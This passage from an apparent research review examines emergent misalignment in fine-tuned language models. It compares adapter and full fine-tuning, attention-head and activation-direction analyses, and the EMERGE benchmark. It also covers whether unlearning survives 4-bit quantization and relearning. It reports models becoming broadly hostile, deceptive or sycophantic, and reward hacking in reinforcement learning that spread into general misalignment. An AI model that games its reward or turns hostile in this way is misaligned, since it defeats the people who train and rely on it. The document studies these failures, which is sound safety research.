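To repair their misaligned models, Askin and colleagues merged the harmful adapter into the model, attached a new adapter and trained it on good answers. Although misalignment had spread unevenly, its rate fell almost to zero in most cases, even when the good data covered a different topic and kind of request.

*An Emergent Mirage* gives a reason for caution about such results. The researchers trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round could make the model misaligned again.

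The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is brittle, which seems too broad because both the rank-1 and rank-32 adapters became misaligned. The evidence against the apparent immunity is stronger, and it gives other repair studies a reason to check whether their good and bad answers are equally long. Askin and colleagues paired theirs by question, which does not by itself make the lengths equal.

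*An Emergent Mirage* also questions an observation about rank-1 adapters. Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition during training, in which the adapter's direction turned suddenly. To look for such turns, the researchers behind *An Emergent Mirage* took the adapter's vector v at step t and compared the paths to it and from it:

cosine similarity of (v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎) and (v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎)

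The measure is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. It spiked at about step 200 in the first phase of training but not in later phases, and the spike did not match the change in behaviour. This weakens the case for using a turn in the vector as a warning sign. However, the published comparison appears to compare the rank-1 adapter's weights with the rank-32 adapter's misalignment rates, so it does not directly test whether weights and behaviour change together.

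### Do different harmful datasets change the same parts of a model?

Soligo and colleagues found shared directions, but two models could represent misalignment similarly and still produce it with different components. Haseeb and Tahir studied attention heads, the units in each attention layer that gather information from other positions in the text. Qwen2.5-3B has 16 per layer.

They ran the original model and replaced the output of one head at a time with that of the same head in a misaligned model. They then measured how far this moved the activations at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked among the top five of 368 for all three harmful datasets. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of heads common to all three would be about 0.001. The real chance of overlap is higher, because some heads may have a large effect on layer 23 whatever the training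 data.

A more direct test of behaviour was to take each misaligned model and give its top five heads the outputs they would have had in the original model. These are the misalignment rates, with incoherent answers in the denominator:

| Intervention | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

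Coherence did not fall, so the improvement does not come from damaging the model. Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the three shared heads between misaligned models. For each model, they measured how much more likely a set of harmful answers was than a set of harmless ones. On average, heads from another model restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads.

This extends the idea of convergence from directions to components, but the evidence is still narrow. The generation test used nine questions, all three models started from the same base, and each dataset had one training run. The method also can't distinguish direct changes to those heads from changes to earlier layers that feed into them. Still, the experiment used ordinary rank-32 adapters, which suggests that researchers can trace misalignment to a few components without restricting training to rank 1.

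### One rate can hide different kinds of misbehaviour

Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to replace the single misalignment rate with eight measures: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It has 3,202 test items, compared with the usual eight questions, and leaves out items on the same subject as the training data.

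For each behaviour, EMERGE compares the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r' afterwards:

Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 0% to 50% scores 0.5, and so does a rise from 50% to 75%, because each covers half the remaining distance to 100%.

Across 104 adapters, the rate on the original eight questions tracked the average of these scores well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It was much worse at showing which behaviours had changed. For pairs of adapters with the same eight-question rate, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 from resampling the test items alone. The eight questions captured deception least well.

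Across the eight models, fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by an average of 0.18. The dataset that first revealed emergent misalignment can therefore look harmless by the original measure when researchers apply a standard adapter recipe to other models.

Models also differed greatly in how easily they became misaligned. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B, with no clear relationship to size. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model did 6.7 percentage points worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

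Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, with a score of 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the adapter may be responsible. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 pass information between positions with a state-space mechanism, which the adapters did not modify. But the MLP in all 64 layers did have adapters, and Thinking Machines had found that in ordinary transformers, MLP adapters alone can learn as well as adapters on every matrix, so the model may instead be more resistant to this kind of training. To find out, researchers would have to adapt the state-space layers too or fully fine-tune the model.

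### Are these models too artificial to matter?

The doubt about deliberately planted flaws applies here too, since nobody would knowingly train a product on thousands of examples of dangerous medical advice. The data are also unusually pure, because Askin and colleagues had a language model write the harmful answers and kept only those that a judge scored as misaligned. Wang and colleagues' tests of mixed datasets suggest that a few bad examples in a large, mostly correct dataset would not have the same effect.

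The usual reply is that researchers train a model only in a narrow behaviour, such as recommending reckless investments, and that its hostile answers about other subjects come from how it generalises. On this view, the tendency to generalise this way is a property of the model, even if the data that exposed it is artificial.

Misalignment has also appeared without a dataset designed to cause it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which the Domingues and Askin papers both cite, reports that reward hacking in production reinforcement learning led to broad misalignment. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Filtering out the episodes that contained reward hacking did not remove the later misalignment.

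This is good evidence against the claim that emergent misalignment exists only in contrived experiments, but weaker support for the detailed findings about adapters. The studies of shared directions and attention heads described here compared only models that researchers had made misaligned with harmful examples. A model that learns to cheat during reinforcement learning may not use the same direction or heads as one trained on bad financial advice.

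## Does emergent misalignment depend on whether an adapter was used?

It did for one mid-sized Qwen model trained on insecure code, where Drake and Eberstadt found about ten times as much misalignment with a rank-32 adapter as with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice badly misaligned the same model, and in some other model families full fine-tuning on insecure code seems to be enough to cause misalignment. It is less clear why the methods diverged, partly because the runs differed in more than the number of trainable weights.

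### The same code, trained two ways

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned models with and without an adapter on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley's experiment, using the same starting weights and prompt format for both methods. The adapter was rs-LoRA at rank 32 with alpha 64 on every linear layer, and both methods used one pass through the data. As a control, they trained matching models on secure code. They ran everything on both the chat model and the base model, Qwen2.5-32B before its developer trained it to follow instructions. For each combination, they trained four models with different random seeds and sampled 800 answers from each model to Betley's eight questions.

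The table gives the share of all answers, including incoherent ones, that were both coherent and misaligned. The secure-code figures follow from the differences Drake and Eberstadt report.

| Starting model | Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Insecure code | 3.41% | 0.34% |
| Chat | Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Base | Insecure code | 1.84% | 0.06% |
| Base | Secure code | 0.4% | 0.1% |

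For the chat model, 3.41% and 0.34% are 109 and 11 answers out of 3,200. After LoRA, the difference between insecure and secure code has a 95% interval of 0.84 to 6.28 percentage points. This interval is wide, partly because there are only eight questions, but it excludes zero. After full fine-tuning, the interval includes zero. The base model shows the same pattern, so chat training does not explain the gap.

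Every fully fine-tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers. The adapter runs varied more, and one of them gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. A group that trained only that adapter would probably have seen no difference between the methods.

### Checks on the low rate

The fully fine-tuned models often answered ordinary questions with code, which could hide misalignment because code rarely expresses a view. Drake and Eberstadt therefore also measured misalignment in coherent prose answers alone. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, they switched to the chat format and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which together raised the share of prose from 26% to 91%. Across four prompt set-ups, 5 of 385 coherent prose answers (1.3%) were misaligned, compared with 6.6% of coherent answers from the same model trained with an adapter. The adapter still produced more misalignment,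 though the gap here is closer to fivefold than tenfold.

They also tried full fine-tuning at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005, for one to three passes through the data. In every combination, at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. This is a valuable control because a badly chosen learning rate is the obvious explanation when a method seems to have no effect. The main adapter runs all used one learning rate, so we know much less about how the LoRA figure depends on the settings.

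### Less misalignment at higher rank

If LoRA simply approached full fine-tuning as its rank rose, its misalignment rate should fall towards zero. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of four ranks on the insecure code and sampled 800 answers from each:

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
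| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The rank-1 adapter produced the most misaligned answers, about 83, compared with 10 at rank 64. That difference is far too large to be sampling noise. But only one adapter was trained at each rank, and the rank-32 run gave 5.1% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 3.4% in the main experiment. The overall decline with rank is therefore more believable than the order of neighbouring ranks.

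A second problem is that Drake and Eberstadt don't state the alpha or the learning rate for these runs. If they kept alpha at 64, the rs-LoRA multiplier fell from 64 at rank 1 to 8 at rank 64, so the single direction in each rank-1 matrix would have had eight times the multiplier of each direction at rank 64. But with Adam, the total change early in training grows with the multiplier times the rank, so it would have been eight times larger at rank 64.

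So the runs may compare a strong update along one direction in each matrix with a larger total update spread over 64 directions. The low coherence at rank 1 would fit a strong, concentrated update. The concentration may matter more than the rank itself, but these four runs can't separate the two effects.

### The gap depends on the data and the model's size

Drake and Eberstadt also fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight models on the three overtly harmful datasets that Turner and colleagues had released. They had the training answers in each dataset rated for how openly harmful they were. The misalignment rates below are averages over the chat and base models, with one run for each:

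| Training data | Rating for open harm | Misaligned after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on good medical advice gave a misalignment rate of about 1%, so the harmful content caused the effect. Full fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment in this model. How openly harmful the data are does not fully explain the differences, since the rate falls again after medical advice.

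The format of the training data may also affect misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training sets to present the same content as either advice or code. For example, a question about eligibility to donate blood became a coding task with a field for whether the donor had started a new exercise routine. The misalignment rate was 52.5% lower on average in the code format. Insecure code may therefore be a weak cause of misalignment partly because it looks so unlike the test questions.

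Model size also matters. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the four adapter runs on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1. Models of these sizes can still become misaligned. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 24% misalignment in the 7-billion-weight model, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports misalignment in a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 with both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters trained on financial advice.

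Drake and Eberstadt predict that an adapter trained on medical advice would also misalign the 32-billion-weight model, but did not train one. Results from smaller models support the prediction. Askin and colleagues misaligned Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of 7 to 14 billion weights by training adapters on bad advice. Turner and colleagues had already shown the effect with full fine-tuning on models of up to 14 billion weights, though they used an adapter for their own 32-billion-weight model.

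In Appendix F of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues directly compared the two methods using a 14-billion-parameter model and overtly harmful text. Drake and Eberstadt point out that they found the gap with a different model size and different data, so agreement between the methods in Appendix F would not contradict their result.

### Measuring movement towards misalignment

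Drake and Eberstadt then looked for the difference inside the models. Qwen2.5-32B's activations, a vector of 5,120 numbers for each token at each layer, make it possible to measure whether fine-tuning moved the model towards misaligned behaviour, even when it answers in code. The measurement has three steps:

1. Take the misalignment direction P: the average activation over misaligned answers minus the average over aligned ones, scaled to length 1.
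2. Run a fixed set of prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and subtract the average activation before from the average after. The result, Δ, is the overall change, or drift.
3. Compute the cosine between the drift and the misalignment direction:

cos(Δ, P) = (Δ · P) / ‖Δ‖

The dot product Δ · P measures how far the model moved along P, and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the whole drift. A cosine of 1 means the model moved straight towards misalignment, 0 means it moved at right angles to that direction, and −1 means it moved directly away. The subtraction that gives P is common. For example, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies it to four QLoRA-trained models of 1 to 3 billion weights from different families.

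For the rank-1 adapter trained on insecure code, the drift had a length of about 88 and a component of 15.1 along P, so its cosine with P was 15.1/88 = +0.17. The cosine was +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. For full fine-tuning, the drift had a length of about 154 and a component of −16.1 along P, so the cosine was −0.10. No adapter had a negative cosine, which is the main reason Drake and Eberstadt conclude that full fine-tuning is not the high-rank limit of LoRA.

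These cosines are small but not negligible. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.014, so +0.17 is about twelve times that. The squared cosine is the share of the drift's squared length that lies along P. It is about 3% for rank 1 and 1% for full fine-tuning, so nearly all of the change in activations was in other directions.

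Over four seeds, full fine-tuning of the chat model gave an average cosine of −0.073 when it was trained on insecure code and −0.065 when it was trained on secure code as a control. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so full fine-tuning on code moves this model away from misalignment whether or not the code is secure. The movement toward misalignment under LoRA does depend on the data, since adapters trained on secure code had cosines near zero.

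The direction came from models that had been misaligned using adapters, so a negative cosine shows only that full fine-tuning did not misalign the model in the way the adapters did. For the insecure-code adapters, the direction and the drift came partly from the same model, so we should expect some positive movement.

This matters because different data can produce different directions. Li and colleagues found a cosine of −0.04 between the directions for medical advice and insecure code in fully fine-tuned OLMo models, compared with +0.77 between medical and financial advice. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Drake and Eberstadt found that the code and medical directions were more similar in Qwen2.5, but the cosine was still only 0.27 after correcting for the uneven spread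 of activations. The behavioural results are therefore more reliable evidence than the sign of a single cosine that full fine-tuning left the model aligned.

### The proposed explanation

Drake and Eberstadt think that the model already contains a misalignment persona, a pattern of activations that accompanies answers a malicious character would give. Strengthening this pattern makes insecure code more likely and so lowers the training loss. On their account, a low-rank adapter is too constrained to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, and strengthening the persona is easier. Full fine-tuning can learn the narrow task separately, so strengthening the persona brings no further benefit. For medical advice, learning the task itself brings the model close to broad misalignment under either method.

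Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that becoming broadly misaligned is an easier way for a model to fit harmful data than learning only the narrow behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt think that whether this is true depends on the training method as well as the data.

They tested the idea by pushing the model's activations along the misalignment direction and measuring the loss on the training examples. Before fine-tuning, the loss on insecure code fell with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the slope was only −0.004. As the explanation predicts, the persona would have reduced the loss at the start but no longer did so by the end. The size of the slope after full fine-tuning also correctly ranked the four datasets by misalignment rate, although a random ranking would be correct one time in 24.

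The secure-code result is harder to explain. Before fine-tuning, moving along the misalignment direction also lowered the loss on secure code, with a slope of −0.37, about 70% of the slope for insecure code. If training moves adapters in whichever direction lowers the loss most easily, training on secure code should also have moved them some way along this direction, but it hardly did.

Another possibility was that full fine-tuning first strengthened the persona and later suppressed it. Drake and Eberstadt checked eight points in a training run, the first after only 11 steps, and misalignment never exceeded 0.75%. Most answers at that first point were still prose, so the low rate there can't be explained by the model answering in code. They also added a penalty for moving far from the starting weights, to see whether a smaller change would make full fine-tuning behave more like an adapter.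 Misalignment stayed at about 1% or less, but even the weakest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%, so these models may have learned too little to become misaligned.

There is also only weak evidence that full fine-tuning taught a separate, narrow skill of writing insecure code. At the end of training, Drake and Eberstadt counted insecure code in 10.8% of the insecure-code model's answers and in 9.7% of the secure-code model's. Halfway through, the secure-code model's share was sometimes higher. This measure probably depends heavily on how often a model answers in code. The average security score of the code that the models wrote separates them a little better, at 32 for the insecure-code model and 37 for the secure-code model, but the difference is still small.

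### Were the two methods trained equally hard?

The adapter's learning rate was 0.00001, half the 0.00002 used for full fine-tuning. By the usual rule, LoRA needs about ten times the full fine-tuning rate, so the adapter looks badly undertrained.

The scaling rule makes up much of the difference. Thinking Machines worked out the tenfold rule with ordinary LoRA and alpha at 32, which at rank 32 gives a multiplier of 1. Drake and Eberstadt's rs-LoRA had a multiplier of 11.3. The size of the early changes depends on the multiplier times the learning rate, which compares as follows:

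| Set-up at rank 32 | Multiplier | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the full fine-tuning rate, ordinary LoRA | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Drake and Eberstadt's rs-LoRA | 11.3 | 0.00001 | 0.00011 |

By this measure, the adapter trained at a little over half the recommended strength. However, the multiplier does not speed up the matrix A's movement away from its random starting values. With a learning rate of 0.00001, A moves about twenty times more slowly than it would under the tenfold rule. Training therefore did less to change which features of the input the adapter responded to, and this may affect what it learned.

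Weak training should normally reduce misalignment, so it is unlikely to explain the higher rate under LoRA. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default learning rate. The gap in alignment between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. A better-tuned adapter on Qwen2.5-32B might have a misalignment rate above 3.4%, or below it if more thorough training leads to a narrow solution, as Drake and Eberstadt suppose.

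### What "capacity" could mean

Drake and Eberstadt describe the difference between the methods as one of capacity. This can't mean capacity to store the training data, because the adapter that caused the most misalignment had more than enough. It was a rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices in each layer of Qwen2.5-32B, and its roughly 8.4 million weights are, by the earlier estimate, about nine times what 6,000 answers of 300 tokens need. It was also less restricted than "rank 1" suggests, since it made a separate rank-1 change to each of 448 matrices.

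Capacity could instead mean the number of directions in which training may change each matrix, but the path that training takes must matter as well as this limit on rank. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest rank-one part of full fine-tuning's change to each matrix, the activations still moved away from misalignment, with a cosine of −0.12, whereas a rank-1 adapter moved them towards it.

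One possible cause is the optimizer. At the start of training, Adam moves every weight by a similar amount, however small its gradient. In full fine-tuning this spreads the change across the whole matrix from the first step, whereas a low-rank adapter concentrates it in a few directions. The intruder dimensions that LoRA often creates are another sign of this concentration. If concentration is the cause, how hard training pushes in those few directions would matter most, and the learning rate and alpha would affect that as much as the rank does.

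The timing of misalignment in other models also fits the persona explanation poorly. If an adapter strengthens the persona because it can't easily learn the narrow task, misalignment should appear before the coding skill or along with it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved rank-32 adapters every few steps and found that, in the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Most of these models were much larger than Qwen2.5-32B, so the mechanism may differ. Repeating the measurement on Drake and Eberstadt's adapters would test the explanation directly.

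### Evidence from other models

Full fine-tuning on insecure code can make models misaligned. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B on insecure code for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001, within the range that Drake and Eberstadt tried. They report that all three models became misaligned. They mainly scored how harmful the models' answers to a large set of real chatbot prompts were, from 0 to 100. The most harmful answers were to prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training data, so some of them may have been to prompts closer to code than Betley's questions are.

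Li and colleagues also tested Betley's eight questions with random tokens added at the end. Depending on the tokens, the average harm score for a question varied by 59 to 74 points in these three models. If that is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, some versions of the questions drew very harmful answers from fully fine-tuned models. The judge agreed only moderately with human scores (a rank correlation of 0.60), but that is unlikely to account for such a large effect. Li and colleagues did not train adapters on these models, so we can't tell from their results whether LoRA would have caused more or less misalignment.

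Researchers can easily mistake which method an experiment used. Li and colleagues list Betley's Qwen2.5-Coder model as fully fine-tuned, but Drake and Eberstadt, who consulted the released training code, say it was trained with a rank-32 adapter. Schreiber and Goldstein also describe the set-up as LoRA.

Using an adapter doesn't guarantee misalignment either. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 adapters with alpha 64 on twelve open models and tested each with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. They compared versions of each model trained on insecure and secure code, and repeated the training with a second seed. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, while three others did with one seed. All twelve models became significantly more misaligned after training on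 reckless medical advice.

Larger models were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The apparent threshold of about 200 billion weights for code may be partly due to short training, since each run had only 43 steps, in batches of 128, and misalignment tended to appear late. They also tested for a shift in the average score, which could miss a rate as low as the 3.4% that Drake and Eberstadt found.

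Insecure code has caused misalignment in the largest models under both full fine-tuning and adapter training. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they describe as full-weight training, and trained Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B with rank-32 adapters. Alignment scores on Betley's questions fell in all four models. No model was trained both ways, so the comparison can't show whether one method does more damage. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B, so that full fine-tuning on insecure code produces broad misalignment directly in GPT-4o, as full fine-tuning on medical advice does in Qwen. They offer this only as a hypothesis, since outsiders can't measure GPT-4o's activations.

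## Does unlearning through an adapter work as full unlearning does?

Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. An adapter can suppress that knowledge, and it tends to damage the rest of the model less than full fine-tuning does. Whether it suppresses the knowledge more thoroughly than full fine-tuning depends on the dataset and the settings. There is only limited evidence that unlearning through an adapter survives 4-bit compression better. With either method, the knowledge often returns after a little more training, so a low score after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

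### The forget set and the retain set

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as a novel, and the retain set contains related material that it should keep. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so researchers fine-tune the existing one to minimise

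L = L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

The simplest choice for the first term is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. L_forget is then the average log-probability of the forget text, so training makes that text less and less likely. Nothing stops this process once the model can no longer reproduce the text, and it can go on to ruin the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that gradient ascent alone reduced scores to zero on the forget set and on the retain set. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who compared LoRA with QLoRA on unsafe questions.)

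Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the model forgets. Let ρ be the probability of a forget example under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The loss for that example simplifies to

L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + ρ^β)

At the start, ρ is 1 and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. As ρ falls, the push shrinks in proportion to 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, it drops to 18% of its initial strength once the example is ten billion times less likely than before. In a 300-token passage, that means each token is only about 7% less likely.

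The retain term is usually either the normal training loss on the retain set or a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token predictions on that set differ from the original model's.

These formulas stay the same when a researcher trains only an adapter. NPO and the KL penalty both need the original model's predictions, which the software can get by switching the adapter off, so it doesn't have to store a second copy of the model.

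### Why 4-bit compression can bring knowledge back

Many of these experiments use MUSE, a benchmark with two collections, Books and News. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set comes from a fan wiki. News uses BBC articles for both. *Verbatim recall* measures how closely the model's continuation of a forget-set passage matches the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Knowledge* measures how well the model answers questions about the forget set, and *utility* measures the same for the retain set. The target for verbatim recall and knowledge is above zero, because even Zhang and colleagues' reference model for Books, trained without the forget set, scored 14.3 for verbatim recall and 28.9 for knowledge.

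Unlearning normally uses small learning rates to protect utility, so each weight changes very little. Compression can then hide the change. Simple N-bit compression rounds weights to evenly spaced levels, and the step between levels is

step = largest absolute weight / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.08, the step is 0.08/8 = 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.08/128 = 0.000625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning raises a weight by 0.001, from 0.0230 to 0.0240:

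| Precision | Step | 0.0230 rounds to | 0.0240 rounds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit | 0.000625 | 0.0231 | 0.0238 |

Quantizing to 4 bits erases the change that unlearning made to a weight, while quantizing to 8 bits keeps most of it. If 4-bit quantization erases the change in most weights, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original, which still has the knowledge.

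Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern after full fine-tuning. The table shows verbatim recall on Books:

| Model | 16-bit or higher | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

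Averaged over the methods with a retain term, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they should have lost when run at full precision, and 83% when run at 4 bits. On News, the more sophisticated 4-bit formats GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much as simple rounding. The exact size of the increase is a little uncertain because a second table in the paper pairs the same 4-bit results with higher full-precision recall for three of the four methods, such as 23.8 instead of 13.0 for gradient ascent with the KL penalty. Even with those higher figures, recall at 4 bits is at least about three times recall at full precision.

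The rounding argument is incomplete, though. Zhang and colleagues reason that a change to a weight is lost in rounding unless it exceeds the step between levels, but a much smaller change can move a weight that is close to a rounding boundary. For example, raising 0.0245 by 0.001 takes its 4-bit value from 0.02 to 0.03. If weights are spread evenly between levels, a change of this size pushes about one in ten across a boundary, and each of those moves by ten times the intended amount. The average change across many weights is therefore about right, but very noisy.

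In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on that noise. They plotted the loss around an unlearned model and found that forgetting held only in a narrow region of weight space, while performance on the retain set was much less sensitive to changes in the weights. Small rounding errors can push the model out of that region. They report that retained knowledge on News increased from 13% to 54%, but the underlying scores are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so this isn't an independent replication.

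Larger changes to fewer weights should be more likely to survive quantization to 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues tested this without adapters by raising the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updating only the modules with the largest gradients on the forget set. For NPO with retain training on Books, verbatim recall at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to zero, while utility fell from 53.2 to 43.2.

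### Do adapters survive compression better?

An adapter also concentrates the change, and researchers usually train it at a higher learning rate. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, therefore expected adapter-based unlearning to survive 4-bit compression. They trained Llama-2-7B on both MUSE collections, with adapters on all linear layers. They merged each adapter into the model before compressing it, which exposed the adapter's change to the same rounding as the other weights.

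Their largest gain in utility came from NPO with retain training on Books, where the 4-bit model scored 58.1 after LoRA and 50.2 after full fine-tuning. The table gives the results for this objective on both collections:

| Collection and model | Verbatim recall, 16-bit | Verbatim recall, 4-bit | Utility, 16-bit | Utility, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, original | 99.7 | 94.8 | 69.6 | 51.1 |
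| Books, full fine-tuning | 54.6 | 41.2 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| Books, LoRA | 22.7 | 20.3 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| News, original | 56.9 | 46.4 | 55.2 | 49.7 |
| News, full fine-tuning | 26.9 | 23.9 | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| News, LoRA | 46.4 | 37.8 | 48.6 | 46.4 |

These figures show a utility gain on Books, but it has little to do with knowledge returning. Compression lowered the original model's utility by 18.5 points, almost twice the drop in the fully fine-tuned model. The LoRA model scored seven points higher than the compressed original, and robust forgetting can't explain that difference.

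More importantly, the forgotten content barely returned in the full fine-tuning runs. Across four objectives, two collections and two measures of forgetting, only one of the 16 scores rose at 4 bits, by one point. The experiment therefore didn't reproduce the failure that adapters were supposed to prevent. One likely reason is that these models had forgotten too little. After NPO with retain training on Books, verbatim recall was 54.6 at 16 bits, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reduced it to 0.4 with the same objective.

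On News, unlearning with LoRA removed less than full fine-tuning did. LoRA lowered verbatim recall by about 10 points from the original model's 56.9, while full fine-tuning lowered it by 30 points. The difference remained after compression.

Abitante and colleagues also searched widely for good LoRA settings. Their search covered four ranks, three alpha values, two learning rates and two training lengths, for 48 combinations, and they also compared different target modules. They describe no similar search over learning rates for full fine-tuning, which may have favored LoRA. However, they reused the retain weights they had chosen for the standard objectives, which could have held LoRA back.

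The paper's strongest evidence for using an adapter comes from gradient ascent with the KL penalty on Books. At 16 bits, LoRA reduced the knowledge score to zero, while full fine-tuning left it at 34.6, with utility at about 62 for both. At 4 bits, LoRA's knowledge score was still zero, and its utility was six points higher than after full fine-tuning. But a model that had never read the books would probably score well above zero, so LoRA seems to have suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

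It is also unclear whether the higher learning rate produced larger weight changes. The LoRA rates of 0.0001 and 0.0007 apply to A and B, not to W. As a rule, LoRA needs about ten times the full fine-tuning rate, so these correspond to full fine-tuning at roughly 0.00001 and 0.00007. The lower rate is already common in unlearning, and the higher one is within the range that Zhang and colleagues used for their remedy. Any advantage of the adapter could therefore come from stronger training, which full fine-tuning can also provide. A fair test would match the size of the merged weight changes and compare how much knowledge returns.

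### Damage to the knowledge that should remain

The evidence is clearer that adapters protect what the model should keep. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. With the unlearning method IDK Tuning, scores on retained abilities were around 0.1 or lower after full fine-tuning, but at least 0.55 with LoRA. The paper attributes this to the low-rank constraint, which makes it harder for the model to overfit a small forget set.

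That matches the usual finding that LoRA forgets less, though here too a lower learning rate might have protected the fully fine-tuned model. Under full fine-tuning, the paper's own unlearning method did much less damage than IDK Tuning, so the damage also depends on the objective.

*LUNE* (2025) reports that its LoRA method beat full fine-tuning on forgetting, general utility and robustness to adversarial tests. To check whether LoRA alone explained this, the researchers also trained adapters with a rival method's objective, and LUNE still did better. However, they kept the rival's other hyperparameters unchanged, and if those included a learning rate meant for full fine-tuning, the rival's adapters were probably undertrained.

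### Why knowledge returns after brief training

A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model for a short time and checks whether the lost knowledge comes back. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Yi-6B scored 78.9 on a forget set before unlearning, 0 after gradient ascent, and 78.2 after relearning.

When a model recovers unlearned facts after retraining, the result can be ambiguous, because the model may have learned them again from the new data. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger addressed this by splitting the facts into two groups that reveal as little as possible about each other. They unlearned both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other. Any recovery in the second group must come largely from knowledge that unlearning had left in the model.

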